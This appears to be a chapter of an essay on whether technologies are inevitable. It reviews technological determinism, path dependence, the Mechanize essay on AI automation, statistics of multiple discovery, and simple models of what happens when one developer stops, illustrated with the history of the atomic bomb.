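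The third step also assumes that the rivals keep competing. If every serious competitor accepted the same limit and could check that the others were keeping to it, a group could refuse the technology and lose nothing. To tell whether competition is the main driver, an investigator can ask developers whether they would stop if everyone else did. Those who would stop are building because they fear their rivals, while those who would carry on have some other reason, such as profit or curiosity, which an agreement between rivals would not remove.

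### Bicycles and missiles

Few scholars who study how people develop technologies defend determinism. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that their field has conclusively rejected it in favour of the view that technology is socially constructed. Much of the evidence comes from detailed histories of particular machines.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) used the bicycle as an example. The usual bicycle of the 1870s had a huge front wheel, because the pedals turned it directly and a larger wheel went further with each turn. Athletic young men liked its speed and danger, while many women and older people feared it could throw them over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker called these "relevant social groups", and called their disagreement over what the machine was for "interpretive flexibility". The groups saw different problems with the bicycle, so they had reason to favour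 different designs.

The disagreement ends in what Pinch and Bijker called "closure", when one design comes to seem the obvious answer. John Dunlop introduced the air-filled tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists did not regard vibration as a problem and made fun of the tyre until riders who used it started to win. They then accepted it as a way to go faster. By the late 1890s the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle with air tyres had become the standard, and people looked back on the high-wheeler as a primitive step towards it. Pinch and Bijker objected to that account because the high-wheeler had been a perfectly good bicycle for its riders.

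Their history shows that people's wishes decide which problems engineers try to solve, but not that any design could have won. Air tyres were faster, and a good chain drive let a small wheel cover as much ground as a big one. Van de Poel points out that Bijker's model doesn't treat what is technically feasible at a given time as an independent factor. That is a serious omission for anyone trying to work out what a different intervention would have done, because some alternatives would have failed however much people wanted them.

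Missile accuracy is harder for determinists to explain. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie found that improvements depended on organisations that wanted them, and did not follow simply from engineers learning more. Guidance technology based on the same physics therefore developed differently for different customers. The US Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which takes great precision, and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT promoted ever better gyroscopes for the purpose. The US Navy at first wanted a missile that could hit cities, which required much less precision. Airlines bought similar navigation systems, but once these were accurate enough to guide an airliner across an ocean, they preferred to pay for reliability.

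MacKenzie's evidence counts strongly against the idea that accuracy improves by itself, but much less against the claim that somebody would have built intercontinental missiles, since both superpowers did so in competition with each other. *Critical Constructivism* cites Pinch and Bijker in rejecting the belief that technology follows a "unique track". The histories of the bicycle and the missile support that rejection, but the fact that people chose among several bicycle designs doesn't show that they could have ended up with no bicycles at all. Most of the critics' evidence concerns design, while people who call a technology inevitable usually mean that some version of it would have been built.

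### Increasing returns and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989) showed how small accidents can determine which competing technology becomes dominant. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. The technology may improve with experience, or users may benefit from having the same system as everyone else.

Suppose there are two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of people, who arrive one at a time in random order. Those who like A get a value of 10 from it and 8 from B, and those who like B get the reverse. Each earlier user of a technology adds 1 to its value. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, someone who likes B will still choose A when

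8 + *a* > 10 + *b*, or *a* − *b* > 2.

So once A is three users ahead, even the people who like B choose A, and its lead can only grow. The same is true of B. If both kinds of people are equally likely to arrive, one technology gets that far ahead after nine arrivals on average, and the first three arrivals decide the winner a quarter of the time. An observer who knew everyone's preferences, but not the order of arrival, could predict the winner no better than by tossing a coin.

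The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each user, while technology B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. A is worth 14 to the fifth person, but B would have been worth 16 if the first four had chosen it. Even so, A was the better choice for each person at the time.

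Arthur's model supports determinists on whether a technology will take over, and their critics on which one it will be. One of the two technologies is certain to take over eventually, but in the first example chance decides which. An intervention far too weak to stop both could easily decide between them, if it comes before either has a lead of three.

Paul David (1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard real-world example of path dependence. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners arranged the letters in the early 1870s, partly to stop the typebars from jamming. When touch typing spread later, typists learned the layout that most offices had, and offices bought the layout that most typists knew. Retraining a typist was expensive, so the layout outlasted the jamming problem. August Dvorak patented a rival keyboard in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which its extra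 speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. On this account, an accident in the 1870s left the world stuck with a worse keyboard.

*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, attacked this account. They found that the Navy had compared its groups of typists unfairly, and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in the study. In a better-controlled test for the US government in 1956, typists switching from QWERTY to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. With further practice, they improved less than a comparison group on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also showed that QWERTY had faced many competitors in its early years. More generally, they argued that when a standard is much worse than an alternative, somebody can make money by helping people to switch.

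They seem to be right that QWERTY is a poor example of a market stuck with a bad technology. But path dependence does not require the winner to be bad. If several layouts are about equally good, their quality can't explain why one of them won, and early accidents become a more likely explanation. French and German typists type perfectly well on different layouts. Someone would almost certainly have sold typewriters with an efficient keyboard by 1900, but the top row didn't have to begin with Q.

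Path dependence is easiest to recognise when separate markets settle on different standards and keep them, as countries do with the side of the road they drive on. If markets start from different places and all end up with the same winner, that winner probably had a real advantage.

### The Mechanize essay

The best-known recent statement of determinism is Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *The future of AI is already written* (2025), which argues that AI systems will eventually replace human labour entirely and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. The three founded and run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy and stands to profit from doing so, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. This is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but not a reason to think it false.

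They begin with physical constraints. Each technology depends on earlier ones, forming a "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. They argue that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. As evidence, they cite cases of simultaneous invention and their estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. They also point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years of separation, both had irrigation, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

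Barnett and colleagues argue that economic incentives determine the rest. They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal, gas and other fuels do much the same job. They think the real test is whether people can give up a technology that offers a unique, large and quick advantage. In their view, nuclear weapons offer such an advantage, but human cloning does not because any benefit would take decades to appear. They think AI easily qualifies, since it could raise productivity in nearly every kind of work, and a country that refused it would fall behind.

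They then argue that full automation will beat tools that assist people. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with no people. They say the same logic applies to virtually every job.

The first half of this argument relies on internal logic and has the same problem as Heilbroner's. A tech tree shows which technologies have to come first, but not that anyone must develop the next one. The GPT-4 example shows that one company moved fast when the computing power became available, at a time when investors were eager to pay for it. The second half relies on competition and is much stronger. The test is useful because people can apply it to a technology before they know what will happen to it. But they would have to specify how large and how quick the advantage must be, and the essay gives no figures.

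It also gives no date for full automation, so its claim that bans "only delay", like Bostrom's conjecture, is compatible with a ban that lasts for decades. The step from AI in general to the automation of every job is weaker than the rest of the argument. Competition pushes firms to automate wherever a rival could take their customers. Courts and parliaments face much less of this pressure because they have no customers to lose, although a state that ran them badly might lose ground in the long run.

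### Replies to the essay

Drago's *Technocalvinism* compares the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. Drago has a stake in the matter too, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist individual people.

He starts with the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even though a handcart needs no draught animal. This is a good counterexample to the claim that invention quickly follows once the prerequisites exist. It is weaker evidence against the argument from competition, because a handcart on rough ground may not give its owner much of an advantage, and no neighbouring state was using carts to win wars.

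Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim, and he is right. They start by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, but end by defending this only for technologies with an overwhelming advantage. He then calls their position unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people gave up was not important enough. That is a fair criticism of how they use the test, but they could answer it by committing to a measure of importance in advance.

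Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute, and solar power cost far too much to compete. Governments and investors paid for it anyway, costs fell as production grew, and it became competitive. The essay treats the existence of substitutes as a given that determines whether restraint is possible, but Drago shows that people can create a substitute on purpose and so make a technology easier to refuse. This is a deliberate use of Arthur's model, with a subsidy supporting the weaker technology until it has enough users to survive on its own.

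The same approach is less certain to work for AI. Drago hopes that tools that assist people can attract more customers than tools that replace them, and therefore improve faster. When he wrote, he could point out that AI agents working alone were still clumsy, but they have since become much more capable. Solar panels also only had to produce the same electricity as coal, whereas a tool that needs a person to operate it has to match a system that doesn't, including on cost. Drago says he can't guarantee it will.

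Drago is mistaken when he argues that people who truly believed in an inevitable outcome would not need to work for it. This is the idle argument that Chrysippus answered. A company that believes someone will automate the economy can, without contradiction, recruit engineers in order to be first. Drago is more convincing when he says that inevitability does not excuse the people who do the building. He quotes an earlier article in which Barnett estimated a roughly one in three chance that wages would crash below subsistence level within 20 years. That estimate is relevant to whether anyone should hasten automation, but it isn't evidence about whether automation will happen.

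Other critics of the essay stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and did not report it as an attack. If he had, there might have been a nuclear war. The example shows that the future of civilisation can be highly contingent, but not that the order of inventions is, because most small events don't change that order, and a late invention in one place often matters little if someone elsewhere makes it on time. The same critics have a stronger example in movable type, which shows that a technology can have very different effects on two societies that both develop it. Chinese printers used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had less effect in China, partly because a printer there needed thousands of different characters.

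Tudge and Schmitt offer a more recent example of an alternative path, the Chinese company DeepSeek, which put efficiency and access ahead of scale. DeepSeek shows that there is more than one way to build a language model, but evidence that a technology can take different forms is sometimes also evidence that it can be developed in several independent ways. DeepSeek showed that a firm in another country could produce a capable model with fewer resources, which makes it harder for any one company or government to prevent such models from existing.

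The deepest objection concerns coordination. Barnett and colleagues treat humanity as a stream, unable to decide anything as a whole. Their critics reply that this describes how poorly states and firms coordinate now, and that people could get better at it, perhaps with the help of AI. If they did, the competition that the essay relies on would weaken, because no one would have to adopt a technology merely to keep up. The critics have shown that the essay assumes coordination won't improve in time, but they haven't shown that it will. Whether the assumption holds depends on how many rivals there are, whether they can verify one another's promises and how much one of them would gain by cheating, all of which can change.

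## How to use the evidence of simultaneous invention

Determinists often cite simultaneous invention as evidence. Heilbroner did, and so did Barnett and colleagues in the Mechanize essay. If Gray was working on a telephone when Bell patented his, the world could probably have had the telephone without Bell. And if most inventions are like that, the world could have done without most inventors. Sociologists call a discovery or invention a multiple if two or more people or teams made it independently, and a singleton if only one did.

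A multiple is good evidence that a particular invention did not depend on any one inventor, provided the inventors worked independently and made the same thing. It is much riskier to infer from a list of multiples that inventions in general are inevitable, including ones that nobody has made yet. For that, we would need to know how often inventions have a second inventor and how often nobody makes a possible invention at all.

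### From Kroeber to Merton

The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber made the argument influential in 1917. One of his examples was Gregor Mendel, whose 1866 paper on heredity in peas attracted little notice. In 1900, three botanists reported the same laws within a few months of one another. Kroeber concluded that biology was ready for the laws in 1900 and not before, so someone was bound to find them then. But the example also suggests that a discovery can be possible for decades before others make it. Mendel had needed little more than a garden and patience, yet nobody repeated his work for 34 years. Historians still dispute how much the three botanists had worked out before they read his paper.

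In "Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. They thought invention depended mainly on existing knowledge. Once people had boats and steam engines, for example, someone was likely to put the two together.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples. He called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", in a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his reasons was that Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and other people made them again. Another, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, was that scientists worry so much about being first. They would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close. Merton therefore regarded singletons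 as multiples that someone's early success had cut short, which is a case of preemption.

Merton was right that a singleton doesn't prove an invention was fragile, since publication gives everyone else a reason to stop. But his argument makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because multiples confirm it and any singleton can be explained as a multiple that publication prevented. Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", in a line quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

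Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, was more careful than many people who cite him. He wrote that multiple discoveries were "inevitable" only under conditions that nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. If it takes dozens of competent people to make a solution likely, a funder who pays for only one project to avoid "wasteful duplication" may get no solution. Merton also argued that other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take a considerable number of them. Losing one exceptional person could therefore cause a long delay, even if no discovery was lost for good.

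### How many discoveries does nobody make?

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed why a long list of multiples can mislead. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each of whom reaches up and grabs one at random. Some apples end up with one hand on them, some with several and many with none. If a possible discovery has *m* discoverers on average, and each finds it by chance and independently, the Poisson distribution gives the share of discoveries that have exactly *k* discoverers:

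P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!

With *m* = 1, nobody makes about 37 percent of possible discoveries. Another 37 percent have one discoverer, and the remaining 26 percent have two or more. So of the discoveries that somebody does make, about 42 percent are multiples (26 out of 63). Price compared the model with Merton's list of 264 multiples:

| Number of discoverers | Expected per 1,000 possible discoveries, if *m* = 1 | Merton's list |
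|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close for small groups, and the expected number of multiples even happens to be 264. Merton could therefore have compiled much the same list in a world where scientists had missed more than a third of the discoveries open to them. ("Missed" here means that nobody made the discovery during the period, so someone might still make it later.)

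The model fits large groups poorly. It predicts *m*/3 times as many discoveries with three discoverers as with two, and *m*/5 times as many with five as with four. Merton's figures for two and three imply an *m* of about 0.9, while his figures for four and five imply about 1.8. No single value fits the whole list, probably because some discoveries attract far more people than others.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a similar excess of large groups in four datasets, including Merton's and a database of protein structures. They concluded that this contradicts the Poisson model but supports Merton's belief that breakthroughs are inevitable. The excess doesn't show that breakthroughs are inevitable, because unequal attention can produce both more multiples and more missed discoveries. If half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 discoverers and the other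 half only 0.1, the overall average is still 1, but 53 percent have no discoverer, compared with 37 percent when every discovery has the same average. The proportion of multiples among the discoveries that people do make also rises, from 42 to 60 percent.

Li and colleagues also built one of their datasets from 12,564 papers that had already succeeded. They treated papers as versions of the same discovery if those papers had displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper instead of the old one. This method can't detect a breakthrough that nobody made. One of their examples is the double helix of DNA. They say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model.

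The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner raised a different objection in 1983. Unlike Price's apple pickers, scientists can find out what others have already discovered, so each discovery makes a repeat less likely. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a modified Poisson model that includes this effect, and argued that multiples owe more to the state of knowledge at the time than to chance. The psychologist Dean Simonton responded to their model in *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (1986), and also ran simulations with different assumptions about how news spread, whether discoveries ran out and how hard they were. The simulations all gave the same distribution of multiples but differed in how many discoveries nobody made. So whoever was right about chance, we can't work out the number of missed discoveries from a list of multiples.

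### Counting multiples

A rate needs a denominator, so researchers have to begin with all the discoveries in a field and then look for those with more than one discoverer. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected several attempts to do this:

- In 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Of these, 63 percent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2 percent said that it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance was about 2.5 percent per project.
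- Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit a protein's structure, usually in confidence, before they publish it. The deposits therefore reveal when two teams were working on the same structure independently. Between 1999 and 2017, this happened for 2.9 percent of proteins.
- Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and stayed in use. More than one paper introduced the same word in the same year in 197 of 3,488 cases, or 5.6 percent, but some of those papers may have had the same author.
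- Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cited together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or about one for every 2,700. The true rate is higher, because the method can't find pairs that few people cite.
- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds examined 1,329 American "patent interferences", proceedings to decide which of two applicants had invented something first. Clancy compares this with about 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period, which gives a rate of 0.02 percent.

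Brian Potter got a far higher figure in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), published on his site Construction Physics. He took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked into the history of each. For 105 (55 percent), he found that more than one person or team had described a workable idea, made a serious attempt or succeeded. Seventy-two (38 percent) had more than one success or near-success. The rates varied little by decade or type of invention.

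Potter's lower figure is still nearly 2,000 times the rate from patent interferences, partly because important discoveries are more likely to have more than one discoverer. Hill and Stein found that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Potter's list contains only inventions with a profound and lasting effect, so we should expect it to have many more multiples than a random sample of patents. Famous inventions are also better documented, which makes forgotten rivals easier to find.

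The studies also disagree about what counts as the same invention. Potter counts the transistor as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent on a similar idea in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs went to file its own. Lilienfeld almost certainly could not have made a working transistor with the materials of the time. His patent is good evidence that someone else could have the idea, but not that he would have produced transistors if Bell Labs had not. Potter also counts failed attempts if the approach was sound. More than 30 people or teams tried to build a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. That many attempts made success likely eventually, but it still took decades. Potter's count of successes and near-successes is therefore a better guide to inevitability than his count of all efforts.

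In science, it can be just as hard to say what the discovery was. People often list the conservation of energy as a multiple, but Thomas Kuhn argued in 1959 that its supposed discoverers had found different parts of it. Some apparent pairs are one team publishing twice. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) used citation patterns to find physics papers from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way. They checked the 80 most cited candidates. In 34 cases the authors acknowledged that someone else had made the discovery independently, and in 30 the same authors had spread one finding over several papers.

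Institutions also affect the count. Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery but not for a technological invention. A scientist who comes second can often still publish, but an inventor who comes second may drop the project or change the design, in which case no patent interference takes place.

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley writes that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. Potter's results do not support "almost all". Even among inventions famous enough for his list, he found no second success or near-success for 62 percent. Some of those would have had one if the first inventor had failed, but nobody knows how many.

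### How long until someone else does it?

These studies mostly measure how often two people do the same thing at about the same time. Anyone who wants to know what would happen if a discoverer gave up needs the chance that someone else would get there later. Clancy makes a rough estimate by treating the chance of being beaten to a result as the chance per year that another person will produce it. If that chance is *r* and stays constant, the probability that nobody has produced it after *n* years is

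(1 − *r*)^*n*.

If an ordinary discovery has a 2 to 3 percent chance of being made each year, the probability that nobody makes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If a project takes two years and the same 2 to 3 percent applies to the whole project, the probability rises to between 74 and 82 percent. But if an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being found each year, it falls to 12 percent.

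The same formula shows how long a period a claim of inevitability has to cover. The probability that someone else will have produced the invention reaches 90 percent after about 22 years if the yearly chance is 10 percent, and after about 91 years if it is 2.5 percent. People might call both inventions "inevitable", but a government that held back the second might gain most of a century.

Clancy chose the 10 percent figure as an illustration, and nobody has measured it. His other main assumption is that the chance stays constant, but it may rise as instruments improve and related knowledge grows, as Bostrom expects, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects.

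The estimate is difficult to check directly because people who hear of an invention stop trying to invent it. Clancy uses rejected patent applications as a partial substitute. Examiners later used about 14 percent of a large sample of American patents to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and try again, so he estimates that at most 8 percent of patented inventions were truly reinvented within a decade. That figure is also uncertain, because it includes some people who copied and leaves out those who searched the records first and gave up.

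Clancy concludes that if their inventors had not found the most important ideas, others probably would have, but that this is not true of the details. He thinks ideas are most likely to be missed when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter doubts that this is much of a danger, because his list includes inventions of that kind, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples. But he admits that he did not count them separately, so the high rate could come mostly from inventions that everyone already wanted. Clancy's distinction matters for restraint because a technology that governments are already arguing about has usually attracted many developers, which makes the higher rate more realistic for it. The lower rate may have applied a few years earlier, when only a handful of people saw what the technology could do.

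### Scientists who could not talk to each other

The First World War is a test of whether researchers with little contact discover the same things. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists cited the other side's work 85 percent less, relative to its prewar share. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less similar each year until the war ended, and did not fully converge afterwards.

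This is evidence against the idea that science has only one possible next step. But the two sides may have been taking the same steps in a different order, and a few years was too short to tell. Different titles also don't prove that either side missed anything important.

The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran describe how Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields of mathematics in Moscow that Americans worked on much less than the size of their profession would suggest. After the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such questions. So a large and well-funded community can miss useful results for decades.

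Some of the most important results did appear on both sides of the Iron Curtain. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently founded the theory of NP-completeness, which explains why thousands of hard computing problems are in a sense the same problem. Clancy also notes that when Soviet mathematics reached the United States, the number of papers by American mathematicians and their citations did not change much. Perhaps Americans already knew the best Soviet ideas or had found them independently. He suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers that had not become known abroad had a Western equivalent. That would be a much better test than anecdotes like the one about Cook and Levin.

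In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, compared peoples who had been separated for even longer. He argued that early technologies appeared in much the same order on different continents, whose inhabitants had little or no chance to copy one another. One of his examples is the blowgun, which hunters in the Americas and South-East Asia invented separately and made in a very similar way.

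Thousands of years without contact are much stronger evidence of independence than two patents filed in the same week. But the first Americans brought tools and skills with them from Asia, so the continents did not start from nothing. Some of the order is also unavoidable, because nobody can make bronze before learning to work copper. Timing is the greatest weakness of Kelly's argument. Smiths in parts of Eurasia were making iron tools by about 1200 BC, but nobody in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived some 2,700 years later. The steps could come in the same order on every continent but millennia apart. The Mechanize essay's comparison of the Aztecs with the Spanish has the same problem.

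### A checklist of errors

Arguments from simultaneous invention usually go wrong in one of these ways:

- Giving a list of multiples without saying how many inventions had only one inventor. Adding more examples to the list does not help.
- Assuming that people who worked apart were independent. Thomas Hancock developed his process for vulcanising rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's, so he might not have done it without Goodyear. Rivals may also share a common cause.
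- Treating two inventions as the same because they share a name. The second has to do whatever made the first one matter.
- Treating an idea, a drawing or a failed attempt as a working backup.
- Applying the rate for famous inventions to an obscure one, or the rate for ordinary patents to a technology that every large state wants.
- Treating a singleton as proof that only one person could have done it. Others may have stopped when they heard the news.
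- Leaving out the date. Someone did repeat Mendel's discovery, but not until 16 years after his death.
- Concluding that an invention would have survived a ban because it would have survived the loss of one inventor.

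## How to calculate what changes when one developer stops

When a technology has several developers, the effect of one stopping depends on how likely the others are to succeed, how long they would take, and whether they all need something that one body could withhold. Simple models can examine each factor separately. Their figures are invented, but we can use them to see which facts about real developers matter most.

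### Redundancy

Suppose ten teams are trying to build something, and each has a 50 percent chance of succeeding by a certain date. Suppose also that they are independent, so that one team's failure tells us nothing about another's chances. The probability that all ten fail is

0.5^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent.

If one team stops, the probability that the other nine all fail is about 0.2 percent, so stopping makes almost no difference to whether anyone succeeds. In general, a team that stops lowers the chance that anyone succeeds by its own chance of success multiplied by the chance that all the others fail. With only two teams, each with a 50 percent chance, that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percentage points.

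Now suppose that all ten teams need the same rare material, and there is a 30 percent chance that nobody will be able to get it. Without it, they all fail. With it, each has a 50 percent chance, as before. The probability that all ten fail becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.3, or about 30 percent.

That is about 300 times higher, and another ninety teams would hardly reduce it. The shortage also cuts each team's own chance of success from 50 to 35 percent, but even if we make the teams better, so that each again has a 50 percent chance overall, the probability that all ten fail is still 30 percent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when a flood disables several backup generators in the same basement.

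A run of failures helps to show whether they have a common cause. If the teams are independent and nine have failed, the tenth still has a 50 percent chance. If they all need the rare material, nine failures make it almost certain that nobody can get it, and the tenth team's chance falls to about 0.2 percent. In real cases, the initial 30 percent chance that nobody can get the material is hard to estimate, because people seldom notice a condition that has always held.

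### Delay

To estimate how long a refusal would delay a technology, suppose, as Clancy did for reinvention, that each developer succeeds at a constant rate *r* per year, however long it has already been working. If the developers are independent, their rates add up, and the expected wait for the first success is

1 / (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ).

The table compares five equal developers with a group that has one clear leader. In both cases the rates add up to 1, so the expected wait is one year if nobody stops.

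| Yearly rates | Who stops | New expected wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0.2 | Any one | 1.25 years | 3 months |
| One at 0.6, four at 0.1 | One of the four | 1.11 years | 6 weeks |
| One at 0.6, four at 0.1 | The leader | 2.5 years | 1.5 years |

The expected delay when one developer stops is the chance that it would have finished first, multiplied by the average time the others need. The leader had a 60 percent chance of finishing first, and the others need two and a half years on average, so the expected delay is a year and a half. One of five equal developers had a 20 percent chance. If it stopped, there would be no delay in four cases out of five, because a rival would have finished first anyway. In the fifth case the delay would average 15 months, so the expected delay is three months.

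The model leaves out how the rivals react when the leader stops. Rivals often imitate a leader, and if they lose access to its published results, their own rates fall and the delay grows. The leader's staff and investors may also move to the rivals. If they take half of the leader's rate with them, the rivals' combined rate rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the delay shrinks from a year and a half to about five months. But the rivals may have been hurrying only because they feared the leader. If they halve their pace when it stops, their combined rate falls to 0.2, the wait becomes five years and the delay four. Anyone who quotes a figure for the delay should therefore say how they expect the rivals to react.

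Constant rates are also unrealistic. Nobody finishes a large project in its first week, and if one developer stops when a rival is a month from finishing, the delay is at most about a month, whatever the rival's average rate has been.

### Cut sets

Neither calculation shows where someone would have to intervene. Reliability engineers find such places by drawing a system as a graph and looking for its cut sets. A cut set is a set of points that closes every route to the outcome if all of them are blocked. Someone who wants to halt a technology tries to block the same points that an engineer would protect to keep a system running.

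Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, drew a diagram of everything a country needed to build a bomb in the 1940s. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind suitable for a bomb. A country could separate it from the rest and set it off in a fairly simple "gun-type" bomb. Or it could put natural uranium in a reactor, which turns some of it into plutonium, and set that off by implosion. The reactor needed either graphite or heavy water to slow down the neutrons. This graph is a much simplified version:

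```
                  +-- isotope separation ---------- gun-type bomb ---+
natural uranium --+                                                  +-- atomic bomb
                  |   +-- graphite reactor -----+                    |
                  +---+                         +-- implosion bomb --+
                      +-- heavy-water reactor --+
```

Each path from left to right is a route. A developer needs every step along a path, but where the path forks, either branch will do. The smallest cut sets include:

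- natural uranium alone;
- isotope separation and the implosion bomb;
- isotope separation and both kinds of reactor.

Isotope separation took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Blocking isotope separation would not have prevented an atomic bomb, because the bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium.

One body can halt the outcome only if it controls every point in at least one cut set. It must block every route, because a developer can take any route left open, and any set of points that blocks every route contains a cut set by definition.

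The control also has to be nearly complete. Natural uranium was the only point in the graph that closed every route, and by the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. This control slowed the Soviet Union. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. But the Soviet Union also obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and found deposits in Central Asia, according to a review in The New York Review of Books of the historian David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Ord adds that low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control for long.

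A graph can also leave out a route that nobody has taken seriously. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a US government history, the British committee that reported on the bomb in 1941 dismissed plutonium production. Anyone who relied on its report would have thought that blocking isotope separation was enough to stop the bomb. A single point on the graph may also represent several routes. American and Soviet teams gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges during the war, but small teams got centrifuges to work afterwards, and they proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods.

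When several countries are working on a technology, each has its own copy of the graph. A government can block any point in its own copy, but it can affect the others only through something they share, such as ore, staff or information. If the copies share much, the countries are not really separate routes to the technology.

### How a British report moved the American project

Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War. If these five developers had been independent, the bomb would look heavily overdetermined.

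They all depended on Otto Hahn's discovery of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. That was a common cause, but it would probably have occurred without Hahn. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) thinks someone else would soon have found fission, and quotes the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who believed Americans would have done so within weeks. Once the news was out, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all realised within about a week of one another that a chain reaction might be possible.

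The next step was much less certain to happen, because a government had to believe that a bomb was worth the money. President Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein signed a letter warning him that atomic bombs might be possible. The committee made little progress, and by early 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. The American programme spent about $15 million in the three years after the committee was set up, and more than a hundred times as much in the following three.

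British scientists were more optimistic. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235. A physicist in Paris had published an estimate of many tons of uranium in 1939. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in roughly two years.

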